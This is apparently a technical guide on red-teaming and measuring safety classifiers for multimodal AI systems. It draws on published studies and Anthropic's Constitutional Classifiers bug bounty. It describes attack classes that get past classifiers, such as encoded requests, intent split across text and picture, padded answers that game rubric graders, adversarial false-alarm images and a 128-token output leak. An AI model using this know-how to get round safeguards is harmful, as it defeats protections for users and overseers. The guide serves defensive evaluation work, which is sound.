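Filling in the table from logs is safer than filling it in from design documents. A developer can put a harmless marker, such as a made-up word that a test build blocks, into each channel and note which classifiers react. Each "tested" cell should include the classifier's version number, because the entry is no longer valid once the classifier changes. A team that opens channels one phase at a time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, should add the new rows before each phase starts.

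The number of rows grows quickly because $n$ channels can be combined in $2^n - 1$ ways, which is 7 for three channels and 31 for five. Few teams can test all 31 well, so most should start with the pairs that the product encourages people to use. Files add more rows because one file can hold several kinds of content. A PDF can include ordinary text, scanned pages and embedded pictures, and a classifier that receives only the extracted text may get nothing from a scanned page.

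Blocking a type of upload is sometimes easier than screening it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes a launch that restricted all video uploads and any image upload featuring a photorealistic person. The video restriction is easy to check because the system only has to recognise a file type. The image restriction still needs a test because the system has to recognise photorealistic people and will miss some.

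### Carrying one request through two channels

If the typed attacks in a round mostly fail and the spoken ones mostly succeed, the safeguards on speech may be weaker, or better testers may have written the spoken attacks. A paired test separates these explanations by sending identically worded requests through both channels, with the same account, system version and grading.

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) define what it means for safety to carry over between inputs with the same meaning. They pair the inputs in two sets one to one, so that both members of a pair have the same meaning and are equally harmful. A system is safe across the pairing if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to its partner. They used language models to generate 500 harmful instructions and made 13 versions of each, including plain text,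 one picture and several pictures. On average across six models from 2024, attacks spread over several pictures succeeded 28.4% of the time, against 16.4% for attacks in a single picture. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, attacks over several pictures succeeded less often than those in a single picture (42.3% against 47.3%), so a developer can't assume the result holds for another system.

The analysis should keep the pairs together. Say that a system receives 200 harmful requests, each typed and spoken. It blocks both versions of 150 and neither version of 20. It blocks only the typed version of 24 and only the spoken version of 6. The block rates are 87% for typing and 78% for speech, but only the 30 pairs with different outcomes carry information about the channel. If the channel made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least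 as uneven as 24 to 6 would be

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{30}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.0014$$

Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. OpenAI uses it to compare ChatGPT Images 2.5 with the previous version on the same prompts.

Harmless requests need the same tests. If the system blocks both harmful and harmless requests less often when they are spoken than when they are written, the classifier may be giving speech lower scores, and a separate threshold for speech might be enough. If it blocks only the harmful ones less often, the classifier is worse at telling the two apart in speech, and a new threshold won't fix that.

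*CSR-Bench* (2026) shows why tests need harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It compared eight models on equivalent queries with and without pictures. With pictures, seven scored worse on safety and all eight scored worse on over-rejection (refusing requests they should answer). The eighth model, MiniCPM-4.5, did 4.7 points better on safety but 8.7 points worse on over-rejection, so a test with only harmful requests would have recorded an improvement.

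Testers also have to check that the model understood both the typed and the picture version of an attack. Broomfield and colleagues found that models properly understood 44.82% of typed instructions in Welsh or Tamil, but only 2.83% when the instructions were in pictures. If an attack fails because the model can't read it, that is poor evidence that the safeguards work. Asking a harmless question in the same format will show whether the model can read it.

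*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting the main result alongside how consistent outcomes are across variants with the same meaning. For a multimodal system, that means publishing both the overall block rate and the number of pairs of such variants that had different outcomes.

### A human study of four models

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) found that adding a picture made attacks weaker on average, contrary to a common assumption that they had shared. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 726 prompts aimed at illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, half using text only and half combining text with a picture. Four models produced 2,904 responses in May and June 2025, and 17 annotators rated them on a five-point scale without knowing which model or format they were judging.

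| Ratings above "not at all harmful" | Text with picture | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | 11% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | 62% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | 39% |
| All four | 31% | 35% | 33% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the format. Pictures were slightly safer on average across the four products (bottom row), but less safe for Qwen VL Plus, so a developer who relied on the average would have badly misjudged that model.

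The paper calls these figures attack success rates and defines them as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response. But they match the share of individual ratings above the lowest grade, which includes "mildly harmful" ratings. Counting only the top two grades, "very harmful" and "extremely harmful", gives about 16% for prompts with pictures and 19% for text. The rate for text is still higher, but both rates are lower by almost half.

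The pairs are also looser than those of Broomfield and colleagues. Each text-only prompt used the same strategy as its partner, but the content could differ. For example, if a picture contained a role-play scene, the text version kept only the dialogue, so some of the difference between formats may come from the content. The study tested whole models through their public interfaces, so it can't separate a model's refusals from the effect of a classifier. The models are also now old.

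Audio research supports the warning against neglecting text. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) tested five models that accept several kinds of media and found that text attacks succeeded more often on average than audio attacks. A red team that tests only the newest type of input may therefore miss the attacks most likely to succeed.

### Transcripts, captions and sampled frames

If the guarded model receives a recording but the classifier receives only a transcript, the transcriber is part of the safeguard and belongs in the test. The same applies to software that recognises text in pictures, writes captions, or selects video frames.

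Transcription errors add to classifier errors. If a transcriber preserves the meaning of 90% of spoken attacks and the classifier catches 95% of the accurate transcripts, the pair reliably catches only 85.5%. A test that used typed transcripts would give 95%. Testers should save the transcript of every spoken attack that gets through and check whether the transcriber lost the harmful words or the classifier missed them, so they know which one needs work.

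For video, the sampling interval can matter more than the classifier. If a system checks one frame every $s$ seconds, starting at a random moment, the probability that it samples a scene lasting $d$ seconds is $d/s$, as long as $d$ is shorter than $s$. A system that checks a frame every two seconds has a 25% chance of sampling a half-second scene, so even with a perfect image classifier it would miss three out of four such scenes on average.

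OpenAI also runs Sora 2's safety models on written descriptions of the output scenes. A classifier that relies on a description can't detect details the description omits. According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI set stricter policies for Sora than for image generation because video adds realism, motion and sound.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists harms that a transcript leaves out, such as screams, weapon sounds, a child's voice or an imitation of a public figure. Its guard has one detector for the raw sound and another for the transcript, and how it combines their results depends on the product. A voice-cloning service might block a recording because of who is speaking, whereas the decision in a voice chat would depend more on the words.

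They report accuracy about 15% higher than Gemini 3's with nearly half the delay. That result needs some caution because, when they built their benchmark of more than 10,000 recordings, they kept only unsafe recordings that transcript-based moderation had failed to flag. The benchmark is a good test for sound detectors, but we can't use it to measure how often transcript-based moderation misses unsafe recordings in ordinary use.

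Kang and colleagues also point out that reading text prompts aloud doesn't test harms specific to audio. Pairing a typed prompt with its spoken version tests only the words, so for the row on voices and sounds, testers need different pairs, such as the same sentence in an adult's voice and a child's. They also need difficult harmless recordings, such as the news reports, safety training and film sirens in the *AudioGuard* benchmark.

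Converting inputs to text can also strengthen a system. Broomfield and colleagues built a guard that restates a request and its pictures as a plain English instruction, then checks whether the model refuses that instruction. On the two kinds of picture attack that had worked best against GPT-4o, the guard cut the success rate from 44% to 6%, while the share of harmless requests wrongly refused rose from 13% to 17%. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative, cut the success rate to 7% but wrongly refused 42% of harmless requests.

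Guards that take media directly avoid the conversion, but their performance on one channel can still depend on training data from another. *OmniGuard* reports an experiment that left one channel out of the training data and then tested the guard on that channel. The guard usually performed well, but training without text reduced its performance on a spoken version of a text benchmark. A developer who changes the text training data should therefore rerun the speech tests.

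### Harm that needs two parts

Some requests are harmful only as a combination. A photograph of a politician is harmless, and so is an instruction to put the person in the picture in handcuffs outside a court, if the picture shows a cartoon character. Together, the photograph and the instruction can produce a fake arrest. A test needs all four combinations:

| | "Put him in handcuffs outside a court" | "Brighten the background" |
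|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real politician | Block | Allow |
| The user's own cartoon character | Allow | Allow |

If the system blocks the whole top row, it is reacting to the politician's face and will hinder newspaper picture editors. If it allows all four, probably no classifier is evaluating the picture and the instruction together. A test set with only the harmful combination can't detect the first fault.

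Combining channels can weaken a model's refusals even when the content stays the same. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) tested two open models with 520 harmful queries in each format. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of queries that arrived through a single channel, but only about 75% of those that combined text with an image or video. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused about 50% of the combined queries. The paper measured the models' own refusals, and a separate classifier might do better or worse. Even so, a developer can't infer from good results on single channels how a combination will perform.

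### Thirteen defences against four classes of attack

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 defences that work outside the guarded model, which was GPT-4o. It also tested two defences that work inside a model. The table gives attack success rates for five of the 13.

| Defence | Visual distraction | Writing in a picture | Encoded request | Intent split between text and picture |
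|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
| AdaShield-S | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| JailGuard | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% |
| QGuard | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 21.6% | 9.4% | 55.7% | 1.3% |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The ranking changes from column to column. JailGuard, which compares altered copies of an input, is the best of the 13 against visual distraction but nearly useless against encoded requests. Llama Guard 4 helps a great deal with split intent but very little elsewhere. QGuard has the lowest average across the four classes, at 5.6%, but MLLM-Protector, which checks the finished answer, has the lowest worst case. Most attackers can choose their method, so the worst case is usually the better guide.

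Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful, responds to the request and contains enough detail, which is stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal. But their comparison gives no false-positive rates, so a defence that blocked every picture would come first in every column. The attacks also come from published papers, and an attack designed for a particular defence might do much better. The table is therefore useful for deciding what to test next, but isn't a sound basis for choosing a product.

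### Safeguards on generated pictures

Image generators offer some of the best public evidence on how layers work together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports what the prompt check and the image check each caught among the same violating images, both in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons before generating an image.

| | Standard | Thinking |
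|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe outcomes overall | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The checks missed 12.5% of violating pictures in thinking mode and 3.9% in standard mode. The two modes still had similar overall safety results, because thinking mode turns many harmful requests into safe pictures and leaves fewer violating ones for the checks to catch. If an update made thinking mode do this less often, its overall result could get much worse with no change to the classifiers.

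The two layers miss the same pictures more often than they would if their misses were independent. In standard mode, the prompt check misses 22.8% of violating pictures, the image check misses 12.7%, and both miss 3.9%. With independent misses, both would miss 2.9%.

How much the safeguards block also varies by subject. OpenAI reports that on adversarial sexual prompts, Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. On hateful prompts, 87.7% of the pictures were safe and the safeguards blocked 11.9%. Testing the classifiers therefore requires many sexual prompts, because safety there depends mostly on them. Across all subjects, the share of unsafe pictures shown fell from 1.64% for Images 2.0 to 1.09% for Sunburst, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

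Pictures can also deliver written information, such as a diagram with laboratory instructions. A bioweapons expert judged that, in limited cases, pictures from Images 2.0 were accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI responded with a biological-risk policy for images and tested its monitor on 772 pictures. The company says the monitor performs comparably to its text safeguards but gives no rates, so outside readers can't tell how well it performed. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for Images 2.6, so the figures here describe earlier versions.

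### Harmless pictures that a guard blocks

Attackers can also try to make a classifier block harmless content. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) slightly altered everyday photographs so that classifiers would mistake them for unsafe ones. A person who finds such a picture online and uploads it with an ordinary question gets a refusal for no visible reason.

When the pictures came with realistic requests, four open guard models flagged at most 0.4% of the original photographs and between about 70% and 86% of the altered ones. The first figure is low partly because the researchers had filtered out pictures and prompts that already caused false alarms. Attackers could also choose which violation label a picture received, such as violent crime, and this worked for about 80% of altered pictures on Llama Guard 3 Vision. Such false labels could have serious consequences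 for users if the service suspends accounts over repeated violations.

The attack requires a copy of the guard's weights, and pictures altered for one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time. A developer who uses an open guard unchanged is therefore much more exposed than one whose guard is private. Ordinary image processing is only a partial defence. Compression reduced the attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and the most effective kind of smoothing reduced it to 61.4%.

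Pictures altered to trigger false alarms complicate the use of the flag rate as a pass criterion. A service with a million requests a day might have a normal flag rate of 0.11% and a limit of 0.2%. If 2,000 requests contain altered pictures and the guard blocks 80% of them, the 1,600 extra blocks raise the flag rate to about 0.27%. The service then fails, even though its behaviour on unaltered traffic hasn't changed. If the developer responds by raising the threshold for blocking, more real attacks will get through, so someone could deliberately cause false alarms to weaken the safeguards.

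A quiet week of ordinary traffic doesn't test for this, because it may contain no altered pictures. The developer should keep the flag-rate limit and add a separate one for deliberately altered harmless inputs. Flag rates should also be reported by channel, so that a sudden rise in image blocks isn't hidden in the total. Since the altered pictures rarely fool a second guard, disagreement between two guards is a warning sign. Sending those cases to a reviewer is better than allowing them automatically, because if blocking required both guards to agree, an attacker with a harmful picture would only have to fool one.

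## Running a round with human testers

Most attackers don't have a private classifier's weights, so they have to look for a way past it by trial and error. A round with human testers imitates that search. One of the best-documented examples is the bounty that Anthropic ran on its first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025. The system is long out of date, but the paper describes the recruiting, payment and grading in enough detail to trace how each choice affected the results.

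The testers had two months to find a single method that would make the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None succeeded. How strongly this result supports the classifiers depends on who the testers were, what Anthropic asked them to do and how it scored their attempts.

### Recruiting

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual sources of attacks as subject experts, crowdworkers and automated methods. Testing on weapons questions requires people to get round a filter and to judge whether an answer about chemistry is any good, and few people can do both. Anthropic recruited mainly for skill at getting round filters. Its public call offered early access to unreleased safeguards, and 800 people applied. The company used a language model to score their written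 answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken models before.

Only about 183 of the invited testers became active, even by the low standard of at least 15 queries and at least three blocks. Reporting only the number of invitations would make the team look more than twice as large as it was.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers represent only some of the people who might attack the system. In a later round, no bounty tester found a method that made the guarded model answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded one. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer should therefore also hire some specialists and report their results separately.

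A short list of successful attacks can mean that the safeguards are strong or that the testers are weak. One way to tell which is to give the testers a build with a known weakness and count how many find it.

### Briefing

The wording of the instructions can change the results of a round. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified 13 ways their instructions differ, such as length and whether they define harm. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers ran every attack against five models.

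Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they were moderately specific. They also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. Success was more common when the instructions included examples and less common when they explicitly defined harm.

A developer shouldn't drop the definitions on this evidence. The attackers were AI models, and people may respond differently, partly because they can ask what an instruction means. The differences in length, examples and definitions also came from only five original texts, so something else about those texts could explain the results. And testers without a clear definition waste time on successes that don't count. In the Anthropic bounty, nine of 113 reports attacked the wrong subject area. If many reports do this, the briefing was probably poor.

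The safest course is to publish the instructions with the results, as Feffer and colleagues recommend. The record should also state what the testers knew about the defence. In this bounty, Anthropic described the system's architecture to all the testers.

### Handling dangerous material

Testers need questions that are close enough to a real attacker's to be informative but don't themselves teach anything dangerous. Anthropic chose its ten questions with this in mind. If the questions are too tame, testers may get many answers that no attacker needs, and the success rate will overstate the risk.

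The grading key needs more protection than the questions because it lists the facts that make an answer useful. Anthropic told testers which of their answers had passed but not the exact scores, and the published paper blanks out parts of the sample answers.

Confidentiality agreements are now common. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) forbids participants to disclose the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. These rules stop working attacks from reaching the public, but they also prevent testers from disputing the company's summary of what they found. A developer can reduce this problem by letting an independent institute read the reports or agreeing in advance on a short statement that testers may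 publish.

### Choosing the target questions

Anthropic's ten questions varied greatly in difficulty. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, but only four did so for the hardest. A method had to answer all ten to count as universal, so one very hard question could make the system look robust. Publishing the number of successes for each question reveals this. Sharma and colleagues also recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would actually need answered.

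A method is also more likely to qualify as universal when the test has fewer questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required answers to ten questions, whereas the GPT-5.5 version required five. If a method has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it works on all ten with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and on all five with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

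A list of ten questions also gives little information about the rest of the subject. If the questions are a random sample and a tester gets answers to six, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such questions that the method would get answered is 26% to 88%. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, use the same calculation to argue that most jailbreak test sets are too small. Even 75 successes in 150 attempts give a range of 42% to 58%.

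The paper on the bounty lists the preset questions as a limitation. Real attackers choose their own questions, and testers who work on the same ten for two months may find a method that works only on those. The developer should hold back some questions and test any successful method on them, as in the sample requirement above.

### Payment

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered, and paid out a total of $95,000. An answer counted once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and further detail earned nothing. Sharma and colleagues concede that testers might have found more powerful attacks if they had had a reason to continue. The lack of fully detailed answers is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of a method that reached half detail on all ten questions. Anthropic's current programme pays up to $35,000, with the amount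 rising with the detail and accuracy of the answers, which gives testers a reason to keep going.

OpenAI's 2025 programme offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The smaller prize is useful because real attackers can combine methods, and a developer that pays only for universal jailbreaks might never learn about those combinations. But when only the first success earns the full amount, other testers have less reason to continue, and the developer may not find out how many different methods work. For its ongoing biology programme, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

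A shared pool rewards testers for succeeding where others fail. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a study of whether models prioritize the right instruction when instructions conflict, hired 127 remote workers and gave them base pay. For each combination of system and task, it also put $30 per assigned worker into a pool and split the pool among those who succeeded. With 17 workers, a lone winner would get $510, but if all 17 succeeded, each would get $30. However, testers lose money by sharing a good idea under this scheme. Base pay makes testers who find nothing more likely to submit a record of what failed, because they still earn something.

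### Submissions and hours

Anthropic required each report to include the message IDs. If a report seemed to answer at least two questions, the company used the IDs to retrieve the original exchanges and regraded them, to guard against testers editing transcripts before submitting them. Of the 113 reports, 17 did not apply, nine were on the wrong subject and two had been replaced by later versions, which left 85 for analysis.

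For most of the programme, testers could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed, which is more help than a novice attacker would get.

Nobody kept a timesheet, so the company estimated the testers' hours from its logs. It divided time into equal intervals and counted a tester as active in any interval with at least one query. The estimate is

$$\hat{T} = d \times B$$

where $d$ is the length of an interval in hours and $B$ is the number of active intervals, added up over all testers. With half-hour intervals, for example, a tester who sent queries at 9:02, 9:10 and 9:50 was active in two intervals and gets credit for one hour.

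The result depends heavily on $d$. If $d$ is too short, the method leaves out the time people spend thinking between queries, and if it is too long, a single query counts as several hours of work. Anthropic asked testers how long they had worked and chose the $d$ that best reproduced the total time reported by the 69 who replied. It paid $50 for each survey response and told testers that the payment didn't depend on the hours they reported.

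To measure the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly fitted $d$ to 45 of the respondents and tested the estimate on the other 24. They set the width of the interval so that it contained the self-reported total in 90% of these trials. The final estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is close to the bottom of this range. Even that may be too high, because respondents may have overstated their hours.

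Active testers averaged about 26 hours each. Many short efforts can add up to a large total and still miss an attack that takes one person much longer to find. Cunningham and colleagues later recorded one that took 100 hours. The developer should therefore report both the total hours and how they were distributed among testers.

### From an answer to a score

A grader has to decide whether an answer contains enough harmful detail to count. Anthropic used a rubric, a list of facts that earn points, to compare each answer with those of a helpful-only model.

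If bread were a forbidden subject, the target question might ask how to bake a sourdough loaf. The helpful-only model answers the question five times. A second model extracts the key phrases from each answer and groups them by topic, leaving out common knowledge and words from the question. It then merges the five lists, keeps the topics that appear in most of them, and notes what each phrase is for. An answer earns one point for each topic on which it contains at least one accepted phrase.

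The rubric below has nine topics. It scores two answers from the guarded model, a short recipe and a long essay on fermented foods.

| Topic | Accepted phrases | Recipe | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | "bread flour", "strong white flour" | 1 | 0 |
| Feeding the starter | "twice a day", "every 12 hours" | 0 | 0 |
| Water | "70% of the flour's weight" | 1 | 0 |
| Salt | "2%" | 0 | 1 |
| First rise | "4 to 6 hours" | 1 | 1 |
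| Folding | "stretch and fold" | 0 | 0 |
| Second rise | "overnight in the fridge" | 0 | 1 |
| Oven temperature | "230°C", "240°C" | 1 | 0 |
| Steam | "covered pot", "tray of water" | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 3 |

The helpful-only model's own answers don't cover every topic. If the five answers score 7, 6, 6, 6 and 5, their average is 6. Anthropic calls this average $\alpha$, and in the bounty an answer succeeded if it scored at least $\lceil \alpha/2 \rceil$, or half the average, rounded up. The threshold here is 3, so both answers count as successes, although neither reaches 6, the score for similar detail.

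Anthropic's helpful-only answers typically covered about two thirds of the rubric, so an attacker needed answers covering only about a third of its topics to meet the "half the detail" standard.

### How graders err

No one could use the essay in the example to bake a loaf. Its "2%" refers to the salt in sauerkraut, its "4 to 6 hours" to yoghurt, and its overnight stay in the fridge to pickles. A grader that checked what each phrase referred to would have given the essay no points.

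According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful reports in the bounty mostly either rephrased the question as something harmless or obtained very long answers that accumulated points. The researchers judged many of these answers to be much less useful than an unguarded model's, and concluded that grading had been the weakest part of the system. In later automated tests, they added a final check on whether the text answered the original question. The bounty had no such check, so it probably counted too many successes.

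This conclusion also favors the company that built the classifiers. It would be more convincing if subject experts outside the company graded the answers without knowing which system produced them.

Developers can also run the testers' prompts on the helpful-only model. Anthropic did this with a random 10% of the queries and found that even the unguarded model gave a harmful answer to only about 16%, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. Safety training reduced the rate to about 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The fall from 16% to 0.5% is a fairer measure of the safeguards than a claim to have stopped 99.5% of attacks, because about 84% would have failed without them.

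Rubrics can also miss real successes. A correct sourdough recipe that uses an unusual method might score badly because none of the five model answers mentioned that method. Beyer and colleagues add other common faults, including a lack of manual checks, graders biased towards particular models or attacks, and confusion between success on one attempt and success after many. An attack with a 5% chance of success on each try has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries, so the report has to state how many tries each attack had.

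### What the bounty found

None of the reports answered all ten questions at half detail, though nine reports answered more than six questions. At similar detail, no single report answered more than five. The best result at that level was six, which one tester reached by combining several reports.

The system that produced these results was too restrictive to sell. Anthropic had set the classifiers to favour robustness so strongly that they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on its Claude.ai service. The sample requirement above allows a flag rate of 0.2%, so the system would have failed it before human testing began. The bounty showed that classifiers could withstand a large group of motivated testers while refusing a large share of ordinary traffic, but it couldn't show that they would withstand them at an acceptable refusal rate.

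### The 128-token flaw

The paper doesn't count one report as a universal jailbreak, though it looked like one at first, because the classifier itself had worked. Anthropic found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a fault in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens, perhaps a hundred words, after the flag.

That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a safeguard requirement covers whatever reaches the user, so the report would count as a failure under one. A test that only compared the classifier's scores with the correct labels would have missed the fault. In a test of the whole system, the logs need to record when the classifier flagged an answer and when the last of the text reached the user. For a voice assistant, the equivalent check is to measure how many seconds of speech play after the flag.

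A pre-release build may also handle blocked answers differently from the final product. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced another round of testing on classifiers the company had not yet deployed. Anthropic's current programme gives testers a free copy that reflects the model and classifiers now in use. Developers who test an early build should repeat the most successful attacks on the version they release.

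Reporting rules can also hide this kind of fault. Anthropic's current programme covers jailbreaks of the classifiers and sends technical problems, such as misconfigured systems, through a separate channel. A fault like the 128-token one might therefore reach a different team, so someone has to combine the reports from both channels before declaring that the system has passed.

### Debriefing the testers

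The reports contain the attacks that worked, but the developer also needs to know what testers tried without success. In Anthropic's survey, testers reported using gradual escalation, role play, encoded text and writing inside pictures, among other methods, and some had used other language models to develop their attacks. For a multimodal product, the developer should add these answers to the coverage table.

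Sharma and colleagues list the chat setting as another limit. Their testers attacked a chatbot, so the results don't establish how the classifiers would perform in other products, such as an assistant that opens web pages or holds spoken conversations.

The debrief is also the time to rate how serious each finding is, because "universal" and "not universal" are crude categories. Anthropic notes that developers have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. According to Quartz (2026), the company is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale with four parts: how much capability the attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover the method. Such ratings could help a developer decide which partial jailbreaks to fix first.

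### The public demonstration

Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. It also reported that 339 people passed the first question, so the participant count seems to leave out anyone who failed it.

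Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants did. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case, because it needed parts of the answer as input and substantial changes for some questions. The other two participants got detailed answers with methods that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

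Anthropic points to two features that made the task easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. The demonstration used different questions and participants from the bounty, so no single cause explains the contrast between their results.

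The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth. When only four out of 339 people succeed, a single grading error near the end can noticeably change the result, so a person should check every attempt that comes close.

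The length of the round also affected the result. If participants spread their work evenly over the week, they had worked about 2,600 hours by the end of the fifth day. If the demonstration had ended then, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that about 2,600 hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak. A developer should fix the length of a round before it starts and report how many hours passed before the first success.

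## Comparing the results of successive rounds

A developer that repairs its classifiers after one round will want evidence from the next round that the repair worked. It can compare the number of successful attacks before and after, but that number also depends on how many people attacked the system, how long they kept going and what the developer paid them for. Anthropic's public demonstration had four winners, but would have had none if it had ended two days earlier. Developers therefore divide their results by some measure of effort or money, though every such measure is incomplete.

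### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Successful attempts divided by all attempts | Whether real attackers would pick the attacks that work |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Distinct serious findings per 1,000 attempts | How much thought went into each attempt |
| Time to first discovery | Hours of work before someone finds a qualifying attack | The finder's skill, tools and prior knowledge |
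| Cost to find a universal jailbreak | Money spent on the search divided by universal jailbreaks found | Skilled labour and the cost of building the tools |
| Flag rate | Share of ordinary traffic that the classifiers block | Which users they block, and whether they stop attacks |
| Computing cost | Computation the classifiers use, relative to the model or an older system | Whether a saving comes from better design or just from newer, cheaper models |

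Evaluation choices can easily make the attack success rate look good. When Cunningham and colleagues compared designs for Anthropic's newer classifiers, they used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. Their best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. But they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, which they acknowledge may understate the success rate. They also chose the mix of two classifiers that did best on the test set itself, although an equal mix of the probe and the larger classifier did nearly as well.

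Attempt counts can also mislead. In the last human round, testers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. Testers could not have devised a new attack that often, so most of the attempts must have been retries, small variations or scripted queries. The count also excludes testers if the classifiers refused 5% or fewer of their requests. This removes people who used the free access for other work, but it would also remove a tester who had learned to avoid nearly every block.

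The time needed to find a flaw can be measured in at least two ways. The person who made the one serious finding in that round took 30 hours, while the whole group worked 1,736 hours. The first figure is closer to what a talented attacker would need, and the second is a rough guide for an average one. The same result can look alarming if a report gives only the first figure, or reassuring if it gives only the second.

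### Zero findings and the rule of three

A round without findings doesn't show that the rate of findings is zero. The earlier calculation for a perfect score on a fixed test set also applies here, if the attempts are independent and each has the same small probability $p$ of producing a finding. At 95% confidence, the largest $p$ that is still compatible with $n$ failed attempts has a simple approximation:

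$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule is particularly useful for a multimodal system because it shows how weak the evidence about a rarely tested channel can be, even when the total number of attempts is large. If testers make 200,000 attempts and find nothing, the upper bound is 0.015 findings per thousand attempts. If only 2,000 of those attempts involved a picture, the bound for pictures is 1.5 per thousand, a hundred times higher. A developer should therefore calculate the bound separately for each row of the coverage table.

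Both assumptions behind the rule are doubtful when people do the testing. Attempts aren't independent if a tester sends a thousand variations of one idea, since they will probably all fail for the same reason. If the 200,000 attempts contained only 400 different ideas, it would be more honest to divide three by 400, which gives an upper bound of about one successful idea in 133.

The rule also assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A bound from an earlier round of manual testing could not have included the risk from this technique.

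When a round produces a few findings, an exact Poisson interval serves the same purpose. The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare, independent events. The lower end of a 95% interval is the underlying average at which a count this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the average at which a count this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time. One finding is compatible with an underlying average of 0.03 to 5.6 findings, and 13 findings are compatible with an average of 6.9 to 22.2.

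### Four versions of one system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* is unusual because it used roughly the same method of human testing on four successive systems and reported the results. The first system had separate input and output classifiers. Testers got past it with reconstruction and output obfuscation attacks, although these tended to make the model less capable. The second system replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier.

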